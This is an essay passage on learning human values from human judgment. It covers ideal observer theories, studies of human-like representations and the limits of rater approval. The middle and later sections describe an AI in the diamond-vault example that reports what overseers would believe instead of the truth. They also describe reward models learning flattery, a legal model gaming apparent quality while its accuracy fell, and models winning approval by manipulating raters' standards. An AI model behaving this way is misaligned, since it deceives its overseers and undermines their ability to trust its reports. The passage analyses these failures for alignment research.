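$$\frac{\gamma\, |R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

$|R|_{\max}$ is the largest reward available at any step, and the last factor measures how far her understanding differs from the true layout $T$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 raises $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ from 90 to 9,900, so a small misunderstanding can lead to a large loss of reward when later rewards count heavily.

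Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walkers in small mazes. In the hardest case, the walker didn't notice the shortcuts and reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method confidently chose the wrong goal as the preferred one, while the joint method chose correctly. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% were right in this case and at least 98% in each of the other three.

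People's answers correlated more strongly with the joint method (0.970) than with the standard one (0.757), but each correlation is based on only four cases. People were also told in the instructions that walkers might overlook the shortcuts. The experiment therefore shows that people can take someone's beliefs into account when prompted, but it doesn't show how often they do so unprompted.

The example also shows why understanding an invariance differs from adopting it. Alice treats locked and unlocked buildings alike. An assistant has to know this to interpret her walk, but if it ignored the difference too, it would never bring her coffee from the bakery. Ignoring what people ignore is therefore a poor rule here, even though the assistant is trying to serve her values.

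### Similar actions, similar verdicts

A system that groups actions as people do may need fewer corrections to learn their values. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. People rated the actions for ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness, and judged how similar the actions were to each other.

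A simple learning program received similarity scores from one of 20 language models, learned from feedback on 25 of the actions, and then chose among the other 25. The more similar two actions are, the more feedback on one affects the program's prediction for the other. Suppose people rate stealing the quarter 40 points below average. With that as its only example, the program predicts that refusing to pay the taxi driver is 32 points below average if the similarity score is 0.8, but only 4 points below if it is 0.1.

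The more closely a language model's similarity scores matched people's, the better the program chose among the new actions. The correlation was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and between 0.23 and 0.61 for seven other qualities. The exception was an action's difficulty, where closer agreement with people brought no significant benefit. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual for people to share a standard.

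The effect was much weaker when nine complete language models chose the actions themselves. The correlation was 0.1 with the average rating of the chosen actions and −0.16 with the number of immoral choices. These models made hardly any immoral choices, which left little room for improvement. Wynn and colleagues conclude that human-like representations help but are not sufficient.

### Which judge?

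Elsayed and colleagues objected that a standard based on human judgment makes it impossible, by definition, to fool a human. The same objection applies to values. If an answer is good simply because a rater approves of it, then flattery that wins approval is also good.

Philosophers have long avoided this by appealing to an idealized judge. In Roderick Firth's 1952 theory, an action is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. According to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows all nonmoral facts, perceives everything, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. The knowledge covers only nonmoral facts because defining rightness by the approval of someone who already knows what is right would be circular. Kawall stresses that, on such theories, actions are right because the observer would approve of them, not the other way around.

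David Lewis proposed a related theory in 1989. In his view, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, that is, after imagining it as fully as possible. He takes valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes they didn't want it does not value smoking. A reward model trained on what people choose in the moment could easily learn to reward what they crave instead of what they value.

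It is unclear which idealized judge to consult. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the judge should be passionate, because passion motivates people to act. A dispassionate judge and a compassionate one might disagree about whether to comfort a dying patient with a lie. Each person could instead consult an idealized version of themselves, but then two people who disagree about the lie might both be right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's single standard partly because it avoids this result.

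None of these judges can label training data, so developers have to use ordinary raters with limited time. A trained model can therefore fail in two ways. Its judgments can differ from its raters' judgments, as in the experiments on reward models, or they can match the raters' judgments when a better-informed judge would disagree. Adversarial images mainly illustrate the first kind of failure.

### When the model knows what the judge cannot see

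Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a case of the second kind in 2021, under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". An AI system protects a diamond in a vault, and people judge its plans by what a camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. On video, the robbed vault looks the same as one that still holds the diamond, so the two are like metamers for the people judging.

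The system may predict the theft correctly, but people can train it to answer whether the diamond is safe only with examples where they know the truth. It could learn to report what it predicts about the diamond, or what a person watching the video would believe. Both strategies give correct answers on every training example and differ only when the video is misleading. More cameras would help, just as better instruments help people investigate hidden features in images, but a search for highly rated plans might still find one that makes the footage from all of them misleading.

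A network can ignore faint patterns in photographs and still recognize a cat. But a judge who cannot detect a theft gets the outcome that matters wrong, and training the system to ignore whatever the judge cannot see would only make the theft harder to discover.

### Where the parallel weakens

Most image labels can be checked against something other than the judge's opinion, such as whether a cat was in front of the camera. Some language model tasks can be checked this way too. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a model on legal questions with known answers. The model's responses came to look more lawyerly, with more citations and legal jargon, but comparing them with the known answers showed that accuracy had fallen by 43 percentage points.

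There is no answer key for questions such as whether a comforting lie is wrong. On an ideal observer theory, the only standard is how an ideal judge would respond, and nobody can consult that judge. Defenders of the parallel can rightly reply that many bad value judgments rest on factual mistakes that people can check, such as a mistake about a dose or about whether a diamond is missing. But people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do, and checking facts doesn't settle those cases.

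People agree far more about whether an image shows a cat than about values. Even on the controversial images that Reznik and colleagues built to make networks disagree, two people usually gave the same answer. For values, an average can hide a split. If half the raters give an action 10 out of 100 for morality and the other half give it 90, the average of 50 matches no rater's view. The raters in the study by Wynn and colleagues were all English-speaking internet users from the United States, so the averages may also miss disagreements between cultures. Rane and colleagues accept that people disagree about values, sometimes violently, but argue that people share many of the concepts they use to describe the world. If so, the parallel is stronger for concepts than for values.

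Time for reflection also affects perceptual and moral judgments differently. When people look longer at an altered photograph of a spider, they generally stop mistaking it for a snake, and we can confirm that they have improved by checking the original photograph. People who think longer about a moral question may also change their minds, but there is no original to check whether the new view is better. Two people might even reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order.

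A language model can also influence the judgments it is trained on. A persuasive answer can change what its readers approve of, whereas an altered picture of a cat hardly changes what its viewers will later call a cat. A model trained to win approval can therefore succeed by giving better answers or by changing people's standards. To tell these apart, developers have to decide which changes of mind count as reflection and which as manipulation, and that decision is itself a value judgment.
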